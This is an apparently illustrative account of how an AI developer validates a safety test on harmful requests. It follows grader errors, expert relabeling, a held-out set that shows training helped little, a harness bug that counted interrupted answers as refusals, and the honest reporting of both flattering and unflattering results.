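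Staff write the first label before the first run. The grader then fails 36 of the 200 responses to harmful requests, or 18 percent. The launch stops while experts read all 200. They confirm 24 of the failures and find 6 more that the grader missed, so the correct count is 30 failures, or 15 percent. The grader had often wrongly failed responses that explained how to find a hidden tracker. The experts disagree about how to judge 20 of the prompts and settle those by majority vote.

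The developer removes the 20 disputed prompts, corrects the grader and trains the model further, using the failures as examples. The retrained model fails 9 of the remaining 180 prompts, or 5 percent. A careless report would compare this with the original 15 percent and claim that failures had fallen by two-thirds. The developer instead has the experts grade both models on both sets:

| Model | Failures on all 200 prompts | Failures on the 180 undisputed prompts |
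|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 30 (15%) | 18 (10%) |
| After further training | 16 (8%) | 9 (5%) |

The failure rate has only about halved on either set. Even that may overstate the improvement, because the developer trained on failures from the test. It therefore tries both models on 100 new harmful requests that the training team has never seen. The old model fails 11 and the new one fails 9, so there is little evidence that the training helped beyond the original prompts. The developer adds a filter for tracking requests and releases the model after a two-week delay. The system card includes the results on the new requests as well as the better-looking results from the test.

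Over the next few months, an outside reviewer reads the prompts under a confidentiality agreement and relabels a sample of responses from several models. The reviewer's labels mostly match those of the company's experts. The developer also finds that models with worse scores give more harmful help in real conversations. The group that approves tests then approves this one for comparing models, but not as proof of safety, because 180 prompts are too few to rule out rare failures.

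Later, an engineer notices that the harness has been counting interrupted responses as refusals. The developer corrects the error, recalculates the old scores, and publishes both the original and corrected scores in the log. A year after the first run, four models in a row have each failed at most one prompt. The developer retires the test, publishes the prompts, and adds covert tracking to its list of risks that have no current test.
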